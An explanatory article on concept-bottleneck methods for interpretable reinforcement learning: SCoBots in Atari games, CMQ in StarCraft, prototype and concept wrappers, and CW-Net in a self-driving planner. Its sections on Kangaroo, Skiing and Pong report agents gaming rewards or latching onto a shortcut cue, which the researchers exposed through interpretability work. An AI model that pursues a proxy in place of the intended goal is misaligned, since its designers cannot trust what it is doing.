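The policies for cooking and tag had neural networks as decision heads, so a person could read the concept values but not the calculation that followed. Delfosse and colleagues wanted every stage to be readable. Their Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, play Atari video games in three stages:

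picture → objects → relations → action

The first stage produces a list of objects, each with properties such as its type, position, previous position, size and colour. The second uses fixed formulas to compute relations from the list, such as the horizontal distance between two objects or the speed of one. Experts can add or remove formulas. In the third stage, a small neural network learns by PPO to choose actions from the relations. A further procedure then trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, to imitate the network. The tree then plays the game in place of the network, so unlike a surrogate, it produces the actions it explains. In the skiing game, for example, one path through the tree steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

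The relations matter because each test in a tree compares one number with a threshold. A tree can test whether the ball is above a certain height, but it cannot subtract the paddle's height from the ball's. Removing the relations reduced the trees' scores in six of nine games, but noticeably reduced the neural networks' scores in only one, since a network can compute the differences itself.

SCoBots have no concept loss. The formulas for the relations need no training, and in the main experiments a program read the objects from the game's memory. The concept values were therefore almost perfect from the start. The table gives average scores, and higher is better in every game, including Skiing. "Guided" means the researchers removed concepts they considered irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards.

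| Game | SCoBot, guided | SCoBot, unguided | Ordinary network | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,043 | 5,080 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 137 | 107 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 69 | 97 | 90 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.9 | 32.8 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 4,050 | 2,777 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 17.2 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 2,411 | 1,055 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −6,530 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
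| Tennis | 0.0 | 2.4 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots are competitive with ordinary networks. These scores support that conclusion, but the ordinary networks had a harder task because they had to find the objects in the images themselves. The ordinary networks' scores also depend heavily on the version of the game. On an older version, which doesn't randomly repeat actions, the same type of network scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix. The researchers tested SCoBots only on the newer version.

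The biggest gains from guidance came from new rewards. In Kangaroo, a mother is supposed to climb up to her captive joey, but agents tend to learn to punch monkeys on the bottom floor instead, because that earns more points. SCoBots rewarded for progress towards the joey completed the level. In Skiing, the player is supposed to pass between flags, but the game gives the reward for this only at the end of the run. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the distance to the flags, and the agent learned to stop between them and stay there. Adding a reward for speed fixed this. Named quantities made the new rewards easy to write, but an ordinary network could have trained on them too. The ordinary network in this comparison didn't get them, so the gains cannot all be due to the bottleneck.

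Removing concepts can also lower an agent's score. In Boxing, the guided agent scored 69 and the unguided one 97, probably because the researchers had removed something useful.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past the other. A SCoBot that had learned to beat the computer opponent had a decision tree that relied little on the ball. The tree selected moves based on the vertical distance between the SCoBot's paddle and its opponent's.

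Delfosse and colleagues found that the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a short delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide. The policy had learned a shortcut that works as long as the opponent keeps chasing the ball. Researchers call this goal misalignment, which occurs when a policy learns a goal that coincides with the intended one during training but later diverges from it.

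To test the explanation, the team made the opponent invisible while it went on playing as before. The scores of both the SCoBot and the ordinary network dropped to the level of random play, so the ordinary network had evidently learned to rely on the opponent as well. Its heat maps had given no sign of a problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is roughly what a person would expect of a good player.

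To fix this, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects so that no rule could refer to it. The resulting agent scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent.

This is the best evidence so far that a bottleneck can expose a fault that people would otherwise miss. The researchers stated a claim and then changed the game to test it, as Atrey and colleagues recommended for heat maps. The decision tree made the claim easy to state because it showed which quantity the policy used. The fault also differed from that of the car that stopped beside a traffic cone, where a concept had the wrong value. In Pong, every value was right but the policy used the wrong concept, so a dashboard of concept values would not have revealed the fault.

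### Starting from pixels

An agent can't read objects from memory on a real street, or even in most games. Delfosse and colleagues simulated an imperfect detector by hiding 5% of the objects and shifting the rest by a few pixels. Agents with neural decision heads learned about as well with these errors as without them in every game but Kangaroo.

*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) describes a version that starts from the picture. A neural network learns to find objects without labels, by reconstructing the picture from its parts and using clues from motion. A second procedure sorts the objects into types by appearance, and a third tracks them from one frame to the next. The agent then computes the relations as before. Finally, if-then rules extracted from a trained network vote on the action.

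The researchers tested several configurations for five games each. The table shows the configurations in which the complete system did best, which used a reduced set of concepts for Pong and the full set for Boxing. The highest possible scores are 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

| Source of objects | Decision head | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game memory | Neural network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Game memory | Rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
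| Picture | Neural network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Picture | Rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | | 16.4 | 90.3 |

The complete system nearly matched the ordinary network in Pong but fell far behind in Boxing, mostly because of errors in finding the objects. Replacing the network with rules could also lower the score in other configurations. In Pong, with the full set of concepts and objects taken from the game's memory, it cut the score from 17.4 to 4.8.

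Grandien and colleagues attribute part of the loss to their modular design, in which errors accumulate from one stage to the next. In Skiing, the system mistook many trees for the player, and the researchers did not try to train a policy on its output. They also found that some objects appear only after a player reaches a certain point in a game, so collecting pictures of them requires an agent that already plays well.

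The rules were also hard to read. There were a great many of them, with long lists of conditions, and several rules with different actions could apply to the same situation. A person can understand each rule and still be unable to predict the result of the vote.

### Concepts in a team's value function

All the systems described so far place concepts between what an agent observes and what it does. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ge, Zhu and Chen, 2025) places them elsewhere. Its method, CMQ, is for teams that share a single reward and need to work out how much each member contributed.

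Each agent in such a team learns a value function, Qᵢ, which estimates how much future reward an action will bring. During training, a further network combines these values into one for the whole team. CMQ does this through k concepts, each with an estimated probability pₖ of being active:

Q̂ₖ = pₖQₖ⁺ + (1 − pₖ)Qₖ⁻

Q_team = Σₖ αₖQ̂ₖ + f(s)

Qₖ⁺ and Qₖ⁻ combine the agents' values with different weights, Qₖ⁺ for when the concept is active and Qₖ⁻ for when it is not. The weight αₖ sets how much the concept counts in the current state, and f(s) depends on the state alone. If Qₖ⁺ is 10, Qₖ⁻ is 2 and pₖ is 0.1, the concept's value is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. An expert who knows that the concept is active can set pₖ to 1, which raises the value to 10.

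Ge and colleagues tested CMQ on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II and on a game in which agents forage for food. CMQ did better than about seven established methods on most of the harder StarCraft maps, and it raised the average win rate by nearly 20% on the hardest group. On one map, the team learned to alternate between retreating and attacking, while several other methods almost always lost. On another map, CMQ had no advantage. Adding concepts improved results slightly on one map and more clearly on a second, but required more computation.

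CMQ looks strong as a method for training teams, but its claim to be interpretable is much weaker because nobody named its 16 concepts. Ge and colleagues' loss contains only the error in the predicted team reward, with no term for concept labels. To find out what a concept might mean, they picked one at random and compared its activity with each soldier's health and distance from the enemy. One soldier's contribution was high while it was probably under attack and strongly negative once it had died. This pattern is reasonable, but interpreting it takes the same kind of guesswork as interpreting a heat map.

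The lack of names also undermines the interventions, because an expert cannot know that a concept is active without knowing what it stands for. Ge and colleagues describe the procedure but report no measured effect of using it. The design also requires the team's best joint action to consist of each agent's own best action, so that the agents can act separately after training. Changing pₖ during a battle would therefore change the estimated value of the team's situation but not any soldier's action.

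### What the bottleneck cost

Grupen measured the effect of concept training on reward most directly, by training ten policies at each of nine values of λ. Policies with λ up to 0.5 earned as much reward as those trained without a concept loss, while policies with λ above 0.75 earned less. At λ = 5 and above, the reward fell to zero in all but the simplest kitchen, because the concept loss dominated the updates and the agents hardly learned to cook. These thresholds don't carry over to other systems. Zabounidis and colleagues used a weight of 10 without such a collapse, but their losses and game were different.

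Grupen's comparison policies had the same architecture, including the narrow layer. The experiment therefore shows that making the layer match the concept labels did not reduce performance at moderate values of λ. It did not test how well the agents could have performed without the narrow layer.

Leaving out an important concept can reduce performance far more. When Zabounidis and colleagues trained the tag policy without the direction and distance concepts or a side channel, its win rate fell from 83% to 23% in the two-against-two game and from 74% to 27% in the three-against-three game. Adding a side channel recovered about half of the loss, but nobody can read or correct the values it carries.

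The bottleneck seems to reduce performance little when the list of concepts is complete and the policy can estimate them well. These conditions are easiest to meet in small games, where a few objects determine what to do and a program can supply the true value of every concept. The results from pixels in Boxing are a better guide to what happens when the policy estimates concepts poorly. A busy street is also much harder to describe with a complete list of concepts than a boxing ring.

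Computing time was not a serious obstacle. Guided SCoBots trained in an average of 7.6 hours, compared with 10.8 for ordinary networks, partly because reading objects from memory is quick. Unguided SCoBots took 12.5 hours on average, and about 25 in Seaquest, which has many objects and therefore many relations to compute.

Training with a bottleneck from the start has a larger drawback for anyone who already has a good policy. They have to discard it and repeat all of its experience, which came to 25 million steps in Grupen's games and 20 million frames in each Atari game. Simulators can produce that much experience overnight, but a fleet of cars can't. Wrapping the trained policy avoids most of this repetition.

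## How can a policy that is already trained be given a concept bottleneck?

In many neural network policies, the layers before the last form an encoder, which turns the state into a list of numbers called an embedding. A simple last layer then turns the embedding into an action or a score. Wrapping a policy keeps the trained encoder and replaces the last layer with a concept predictor and a decision head. If the encoder's weights stay frozen, only these two new parts need training. They can train on recorded states, with the original policy's choices as the targets.

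### Adding concepts to a trained classifier

Researchers first did this with image classifiers. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, began by finding a direction in the embedding for each concept. For a concept such as stripes, they took 50 pairs of pictures with and without it, computed the embeddings, and fitted the flat boundary that best separated the two groups. The direction at right angles to that boundary is the concept's vector, c. For a new picture with embedding z, the concept's value is

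(z · c) / ‖c‖²

If z is (3, 1) and the vector for stripes is (1, 1), the value for stripes is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. The team then trained a weighted sum of these values to predict the class, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero so that a person has fewer weights to read.

The concept pictures can come from a different dataset, so the classifier's own training pictures need no concept labels. The team also tried replacing the labelled pictures with words such as "stripes", which they turned into vectors using CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a shared embedding space. This worked well for everyday concepts, but the team considers CLIP less reliable for specialised ones, such as the blue-whitish veil that dermatologists look for in skin lesions.

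| Task | Original model | Concepts only | Concepts and side channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| Birds | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions, original dataset | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions, new dataset | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The first three rows show accuracy. The skin lesion scores are the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the concept-only results comparable to the original model's on every dataset except CIFAR-100, but that is hard to accept for CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by 11 percentage points. The result on the original lesion dataset is more impressive, because the model had only eight concepts.

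The side channel is a second weighted sum that goes straight from the embedding to the answer. The team trained it last, to correct the concept part's errors. It left most confident answers unchanged, but the team acknowledges that it may outweigh the concept part when the concepts are insufficient.

A person can also edit the weights of the decision head. Deleting a weight changes every later prediction. This would be especially useful for a policy, because correcting a concept value affects only one decision.

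### Why matching the original proves little about the concepts

A converted model that performs as well as the original does not necessarily have good concepts. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the concept vectors with random ones. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors and approached that of the original classifier. Bottlenecks with real concepts did only marginally better than those with the same number of random ones.

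This happens because a trained decision head can recover the embedding from the concept values. Suppose the embeddings vary in only two ways, z₁ and z₂, and two meaningless "concepts" measure z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. If their values are 3 and 1, then z₁ must be 2 and z₂ must be 1, so the decision head can compute whatever the old last layer computed. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more but seem to vary in far fewer independent ways, so a modest number of concepts may be enough. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that the embedding can be recovered exactly when the embeddings fill a flat subspace and there are at least as many random concepts as that subspace has dimensions.

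They also used artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes, for which they knew the true concepts. They trained one concept predictor on pictures that looked very different from those in the task, such as abstract patterns. Its concept accuracy on the task pictures was only 77%, but a decision head trained on its output still classified the shapes with 100% accuracy. When they replaced that head with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes, accuracy fell to 21%, because the trained head had been compensating for the wrong concept values. When they trained the concept predictor on pictures from the task itself, both the trained head and the correct rule reached 100%.

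If a policy earns the same reward after wrapping, this therefore shows only that the wrapping did not hurt its performance. Testing whether "close to cyclist" responds to cyclists requires labels from the situations the policy will meet. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the embeddings of the concept pictures from those of the task pictures. The better it separated them, the larger the concept errors were, with a correlation above 0.9. An engineer could use the same check as a warning sign by comparing embeddings from a car's labelled drives with those from a new city, without labelling anything in the new city.

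### Deciding by resemblance to examples

The first well-known wrapper for policies, the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), used examples instead of concept labels. Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) introduced it in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*. A prototype is a stored state that stands for an action, such as a picture of the road during a right turn. The agent has to choose its actions by comparing the current state with the prototypes.

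Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco (2023), in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, set out the calculation. The original agent computes its action from the embedding z as Wz + b. PW-Net keeps the encoder and discards W and b. For each action i and prototype j, a small trained layer converts z into a new vector. PW-Net then measures the distance d between this vector and the prototype, and turns it into a similarity:

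sim = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If it is 0.0001, a perfect match has a similarity of 9.2, a distance of 1 gives 0.7, and a distance of 3 gives 0.1. The output for action i is a weighted sum of these similarities:

aᵢ = Σⱼ W′ᵢⱼ simᵢⱼ

People choose the prototypes and the weights W′. For steering, they might give a right turn a weight of +1 and a left turn −1. A state at a distance of 1 from the right turn and 3 from the left turn then produces 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, a moderate turn to the right. Training adjusts only the small layers in between until the outputs match those of the original agent.

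The resulting explanation is that the car steers right because the scene resembles a certain right turn. A person can check the picture of that turn, but has to guess which property of the scene matters, such as the bend or the edge of the road. Scenes that PW-Net treats as similar may also look quite different to a person, because it measures distance after the trained layers have transformed the embedding. And since each prototype stands for an action, it illustrates *what* the agent is doing better than *why*. For example, a picture of earlier braking mostly provides a precedent for braking, rather than a reason such as "close to cyclist".

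Kenny, Tucker and Shah also ran a user study. They found that PW-Net helped people judge when to trust the agent and improved their performance on the task, compared with both standard explanation methods and an unexplained black box.

### Choosing the examples automatically

Choosing prototypes by hand takes expertise, and letting the network learn them can make the policy much worse. When Borzillo and colleagues made both the prototypes and the final weights trainable in a simple version of PW-Net, its reward in a car racing game fell from 219 to 112. Their own design recovered the lost reward. It lets actions share a pool of prototypes, starts the pool from clusters of recorded states, and regularly replaces each learned prototype with the nearest real state.

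In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) choose the prototypes before training the wrapper. They run the original agent and record each embedding together with the action it led to. For continuous actions, they label each state with its strongest control, such as braking. A small network then learns to place states with the same action close together and states with different actions far apart, while preserving the local arrangement of the embeddings. It also learns a central point for each action. The recorded state nearest to that point becomes the prototype, so every prototype is a state the agent encountered. They then train PW-Net with these prototypes held fixed.

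| Average reward | Original agent | PW-Net | Automatic prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.6 | 220.7 | 220.9 |
| Pong | 12.1 | 10.7 | 15.0 |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.3 | 308.3 | 312.1 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.8 | 216.4 | 218.0 |
| Acrobot | −85.5 | −84.7 | −83.1 |
| Humanoid Standup | 74,931 | 74,980 | 75,113 |

The original PW-Net experiments covered the first four tasks. The last two had no hand-picked prototypes, so Vamshi and Yang gave PW-Net the average embedding for each action as prototypes. The differences are mostly small, except in Pong, where the comparison is less direct because they took PW-Net's score from the earlier work but measured the other two scores themselves. Prototypes need to be selected carefully, since using ordinary cluster centres cut the reward to −1.6 in Car Racing and to −19.5 in Pong, where the worst possible score is −21.

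Humanoid Standup has 17 continuous controls and its state is a long list of physical measurements, so picking prototypes by hand is impractical. Prototypes can be selected automatically instead, but even a well-chosen one is a list of joint positions and speeds, which is hard to read as an explanation.

Vamshi and Yang tested readability in Car Racing, a visual game. One group of 25 people saw the automatic prototypes. Another 25 read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Everyone then looked at 20 scenes and rated how likely the car was to drive safely. The car drove safely in the ten scenes from the normal game and failed in the other ten, which had new road types and red obstacles.

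Both groups gave similar ratings to the normal scenes, but people who had seen the prototypes were better at anticipating failure in the unfamiliar ones. The prototypes may have helped simply by showing what a normal track looks like, which would make a red obstacle stand out. A third group shown random training pictures would have tested this. People also rated how well each prototype represented its action, and slightly preferred the hand-picked ones for every action except accelerating.

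### The Concept-Wrapper Network

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) uses named concepts instead of prototypes. It produced the dashboard readings in the car that stopped beside a traffic cone. Two of PW-Net's designers, Kenny and Shah, worked on it with engineers from the self-driving car company Motional.

The original planner chooses among 146 candidate trajectories, which are short paths that the car could follow next. Its encoder turns each candidate, in the context of the current scene, into an embedding. A final reward layer then gives the embedding a score, and the car follows the path with the highest score. CW-Net changes only the part after the encoder:

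1. The frozen encoder produces an embedding zᵢ for each candidate path i, exactly as before.
2. A concept predictor takes the place of the reward layer and turns each embedding into concept values, ĉᵢ = g(zᵢ).
3. A new decision head computes a score from those values alone, rᵢ = f(ĉᵢ), and the car follows the path with the highest score.

Training uses two losses. The concept loss compares the concept values with their labels, as in any concept bottleneck model. The agreement loss compares the new choice of path with the original planner's choice. If the scores become probabilities in the usual way, and the original planner chose path p, the agreement loss is

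L_agree = −log(exp(r_p) / Σᵢ exp(rᵢ))

with the sum running over all 146 candidates. The loss is small when path p scores well above the others. The target is the planner's choice, not a human driver's, so if the planner tends to stop for no good reason, CW-Net should learn to do so too. That is the right target for anyone who wants to understand the planner's faults.

Wrapping a trained policy saves training experience, but it may not reduce the number of labels needed. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026) reports that the concept predictor was trained on 130 million example scenes, each with several labelled concepts. Post-hoc classifiers needed only 50 pairs of pictures per concept.

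### Two paths and three concepts

Suppose there are only two candidate paths: in one the car drives on, and in the other it stops. The decision head is a weighted sum of the three concepts from the braking example. A higher score now means a better path, so the weights have the opposite signs.

| Concept | Weight | Value if driving on | Value if stopping | Contribution to choosing the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
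| Approaching stopped vehicle | −4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | +2.4 |
| Close to cyclist | −3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Lane ahead clear | +2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| **Score** | | **−2.5** | **−0.5** | **+2.0** |

The car stops because stopping scores −0.5 and driving on scores −2.5. The last column, which lists each weight multiplied by the difference between the two paths, shows that "approaching stopped vehicle" is the deciding concept. If the safety driver sets that concept to 0 for both paths, driving on scores 1.1 and stopping scores 0.7, so the car drives on.

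In this design, a concept affects the choice only if its value differs between paths. If a cyclist appeared and "close to cyclist" rose to 0.9 for both paths, both scores would fall by 2.4 and the choice would stay the same. With a neural network as the decision head, a concept with the same value for every path could still affect the choice by changing the effect of other concepts, but the contributions would be harder to calculate.

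The example also shows how the two losses can conflict. A difference of 2.0 between the scores gives stopping a probability of 88%. If the original planner stopped too, the agreement loss is −log 0.88, or only 0.13. If no vehicle was there, however, and the true labels for driving on were 0, 0 and 1, the concept losses for that path are 2.3, 0.1 and 0.4, a total of 2.8. The concept loss pushes the false value of 0.9 down, while the agreement loss penalizes any change that makes CW-Net less likely to copy the planner's mistaken stop.

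If both losses train the concept predictor, "approaching stopped vehicle" could be high because the encoder represents the scene much as it represents a stopped vehicle, or because the predictor has learned to use this concept simply because it leads to braking. The dashboard reading would be the same in both cases. Sequential training would rule out the second explanation, but it would probably reduce agreement with the original policy.

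### A concept predictor beside the planner

CW-Net also has a parallel variant, in which the original reward layer still chooses the path. A concept predictor reads the same embeddings but sends its values only to the dashboard, so the car drives exactly as it did before. This would appeal to a company that has already tested its planner and doesn't want to repeat the tests.

The drawback is that the concept values no longer affect how the car drives. Suppose one number in the embedding responds to stopped vehicles and another to traffic cones, and both tend to be high around roadworks in the recorded drives. The reward layer uses only the number for cones, while the concept predictor has learned to use the number for stopped vehicles. When the car brakes at roadworks, the display almost always shows "approaching stopped vehicle", and a stopped vehicle is usually there. But the car would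 still brake if the vehicle left and the cones remained, so the concept predictor can describe the scene correctly without identifying the cause of the braking.

An intervention can't reveal this, just as it can't for concepts added through an auxiliary loss. Koh and colleagues describe the same limit for probes on ordinary networks, where it is unclear how to change the network's activity to alter one concept alone, even when a combination of neurons predicts that concept well.

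The main version of CW-Net avoids the problem by making the concepts the only route to a score. Tomov (2026), one of the system's developers at Motional, stresses in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the explanations are not guesses made afterwards. The bottleneck can explain which path the planner chose, but other parts of the car can overrule that choice. In a test described in the same article, a separate safety system, not the planner, braked for a cyclist. Tomov's claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it is therefore slightly too strong.

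### Which policy does the explanation describe?

MIT News describes CW-Net as working "without altering the original deep learning model". The encoder is unchanged, but the complete policy is different because a new decision head now chooses the path. The concept values are faithful to this wrapped policy in the sense that its choice depends only on them. They explain the original planner only to the extent that the wrapped policy matches it.

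Equal performance is weak evidence that a wrapper makes the same decisions as the original agent. In Pong, Borzillo and colleagues found that PW-Net chose the same action as the agent it copied in 89% of cases, and their own version did so in 88%. The original agent's average reward was 11.9, compared with 10.7 for PW-Net and 13.0 for their version. Their version therefore played better than the agent it was supposed to explain, which it could only do by making different decisions. Vamshi and Yang present this freedom as an advantage, because good prototypes may let a wrapper generalise better than the original. That may help someone who wants a better player, but it is less useful for finding out why the original agent lost a point.

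Average agreement can also be high even when the wrapped planner differs from the original in the cases that matter most. A car spends most of its time following a lane, where nearly any two competent planners choose similar paths. The wrapped planner could therefore match the original on 99% of scenes and still differ on most of the unexpected stops.

Which policy to explain depends on why someone wants the explanation. If the wrapped policy is driving the car, a passenger who asks why it stopped needs an explanation of that policy. An engineer who wants to repair the original policy, or to explain a crash that happened before the wrapping, needs to know whether both policies make the same choice in the scene in question. This is easy to check, because the original reward layer can score the same 146 embeddings. If the choices differ, the engineer should not use the concept values to explain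 the original. If they agree, the concept values are better evidence about the original, but the two policies may still have chosen the same path for different reasons.

### What if the frozen layers never encoded a concept?

A frozen encoder's embeddings contain only information that was useful in its original training. Suppose the encoder produces the same embedding whether or not a cyclist is beside the road. Any concept predictor that reads this embedding must give the same value in both cases, however many labelled cyclists it was trained on. If cyclists are present in 1% of such scenes, its best estimate is always 0.01, so the dashboard will show almost no chance of a cyclist even as the car approaches one.

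This would be a failure in an ordinary concept bottleneck model, but CW-Net's developers argue that it is informative here, because if the planner's embeddings don't distinguish a cyclist, the planner can't be taking the cyclist into account, and the driver should know that. Tomov reports that a safety driver became more cautious around a cyclist after noticing that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist.

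The reply is sound when the information really is missing from the embedding, because the original reward layer had no other source, so the concept cannot have influenced the original planner's score. But a concept that is easy to read from the embedding may also have had no effect on the original planner, because the old reward layer may not have used it. The new decision head might use it, which would make the wrapped policy more careful around cyclists than the planner it was meant to explain.

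A low reading can also have more ordinary causes. The concept predictor may be too simple to extract the information from the embedding, or it may have seen too few cyclists in training. To find the cause, an engineer could train a second, more flexible predictor on the same embeddings, and a third on the full record of the scene. If the flexible one succeeds, the embedding contained the information and the first predictor missed it. If only the predictor with the full record succeeds, the encoder has probably lost the information about the cyclist. If all three fail, the problem is more likely in the labels or the sensor data, and the engineer can learn little about the planner from the low reading.

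Unfreezing the encoder and training it on the concept labels could add the missing concept. The dashboard would then respond to cyclists, and the car might become safer around them. But the new embeddings would no longer show what the original planner did not represent.

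## What happened when concept explanations were tested in a real car?

MIT and Motional published their tests of CW-Net in *Nature* in September 2026. The figures for driving performance, concept accuracy and a 120-person study come from Kenny and colleagues' 2024 preprint, so they describe the system as it was then. The two institutions' announcements add accounts of the road tests and of later studies of whether people could predict the car's behaviour.

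### The planner and its safety net

CW-Net wrapped a modified version of DriveIRL, a planner that Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues tested in traffic on the Las Vegas Strip (*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). In DriveIRL, hand-written code first proposes 50 to 150 paths along the route, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A safety filter then discards any path that would bring the car within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead if that vehicle braked hard, and a neural network scores the remaining paths.

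The network is small, with about 88,700 weights. Its inputs are quantities that engineers chose, such as the time to a possible collision and the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, rather than camera images. Phan-Minh and colleagues mainly wanted it to follow traffic well, so they left recordings with lane changes out of the training data. With the safety filter on, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles on the Strip, and the safety driver took over only in zones where the test rules required it.

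The planner was competent at a narrow job, and Tomov describes the version in the CW-Net tests as an earlier, experimental one with "notable gaps". These gaps made it a convenient test subject because there were many faults for the explanations to reveal. With a better planner, a larger share of the strange readings on the dashboard would be mistakes by the concept predictor. The results also may not carry over to a planner that works directly from camera images, which might organise its embeddings quite differently.

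On the road, the planner's chosen path went through a system called *Lab2Car* before it reached the steering and brakes. Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) built Lab2Car to make experimental planners safe enough to test. It turns the road edges and the predicted positions of other road users into limits on where the car may be at each moment. It then computes a smooth path that stays within those limits while following the planner's path as closely as possible.

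In simulations with another planner, having Lab2Car take obstacles into account cut the average number of front collisions from 0.057 to 0.008 per scenario. On a test track with the same planner, the safety driver twice had to keep the car from hitting the vehicle ahead while Lab2Car was ignoring moving obstacles. Once Lab2Car took them into account, the driver no longer had to step in.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that this protection can hide a planner's unsafe behaviour, and suggest detecting it by comparing the sketch with the final path. The dashboard can also miss this behaviour, because its concept values explain only the planner's choice.

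### Did the wrapped planner drive as well?

Kenny and colleagues compared the wrapped planner with the original on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In their preprint, they reported a difference in driving performance of under 1%. Tomov gives the same figure but describes it as a comparison with "top autonomous driving algorithms".

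*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways nuPlan can test a planner. In an open-loop test, the simulated car repeats the human driver's route, and the score depends on how close the planner's proposals come to that route. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the planner's own path, so an early mistake changes the situations it faces later. The closed-loop score rewards progress, comfort, obeying the speed limit and keeping a safe time gap to other road users.

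A difference of under 1% is a good result for a planner that has to base every choice on named concepts, and it fits the developers' aim of explaining a planner without making it drive worse. But an average can hide rare, serious differences. In nuPlan's closed-loop scoring, a collision that is the car's fault can reduce a scenario's score to zero. Suppose the original planner scores 0.90 in each of 200 scenarios, and the wrapped planner scores zero in one because of such a collision and matches the original in the rest. The wrapped planner's average would be 0.8955, only 0.5% lower.

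The benchmark is also a weak test of driving near cyclists. In its most realistic mode, simulated cars react to the planner's car, but cyclists and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements. Karnchanachari and colleagues chose this because cyclists and pedestrians are hard to model. They also left out recordings made at night or in heavy rain, which would have reduced the quality of the automatic labels.

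### How accurate were the concepts?

The concept predictor did much worse. The preprint gives an accuracy of 54% and an F1 score of 0.31. It also gives a recall of 77%, which is the share of true cases that CW-Net reported, and a precision of 23%, which means that CW-Net raised more than three false alarms for every correct report.

A single concept with the same accuracy, precision and recall would produce roughly these counts in 1,000 scenes:

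| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports the concept | 126 | 422 |
| Model does not report it | 38 | 414 |

The model would be right in 540 scenes, compared with 836 for a program that always answered "absent". These counts give an F1 score of 0.35 rather than 0.31, presumably because the preprint's figures are averages over concepts with very different scores.

Part of the problem is that many concepts are rare. Phan-Minh and colleagues had tagged their recordings with some of the concept names that CW-Net later used. Their tag "approaching stopped vehicle", which meant that the car was moving towards a stopped vehicle less than 10 metres ahead, applied to 8.4% of their scenes. A detector that reported this concept at random would have a precision of 8.4%, so a precision of 23% would be well above chance. But a detector with that precision and a recall of 77%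 would still raise a false alarm in about 24% of the scenes with no stopped vehicle, which is a lot for someone watching a dashboard.

MIT News credits the large labelled dataset with accurate concept recognition "in a wide range of settings". The preprint's scores do not support that description, at least for the version it covers.

The averages also hide a large gap between concepts, with an F1 score of 0.82 for "slow" and about zero for "bike". The planner's inputs probably explain the gap. DriveIRL receives the car's own speed, which is enough to tell whether the car is going slowly. The planner in the CW-Net tests had no input features for cyclists, so its embeddings gave the concept predictor almost no information about them.

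Leakage could explain how the planner drove almost as well as before when so many of its concept values were wrong.

Low precision is somewhat less damaging here because the safety driver saw percentages rather than yes-or-no reports. A reading that is often too high may still help the driver anticipate a stop if it rises sharply just before each one.

### The traffic cone

According to MIT News, the road tests took place on a private track in a Motional robotaxi with a safety driver. Tomov says the team also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas.

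In the cone case, the team removed the cone and the car still stopped, with the same false rise in "approaching stopped vehicle", so the driver's theory was wrong. The driver could now expect a stop there with or without a cone. Tomov writes that the explanation also helped the researchers resolve the fault.

Removing the cone would have refuted the driver's theory even without a dashboard, but the dashboard reading gave the team a reason to doubt that theory and an alternative to it. Tomov goes further, saying that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its past training data. That is plausible, but the concept predictor raised so many false alarms that it might have made the mistake itself. Driving the unwrapped planner past the same spot would help distinguish the two explanations.

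### The cyclist

In the cyclist case, the car stopped on every approach, so the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The concept readings showed that it had not, and the driver became more careful.

Later analysis showed that this caution was justified. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and the car stopped only because an emergency braking procedure was triggered when it got too close. Neither announcement identifies that procedure as Lab2Car, although preventing such collisions is one of Lab2Car's functions.

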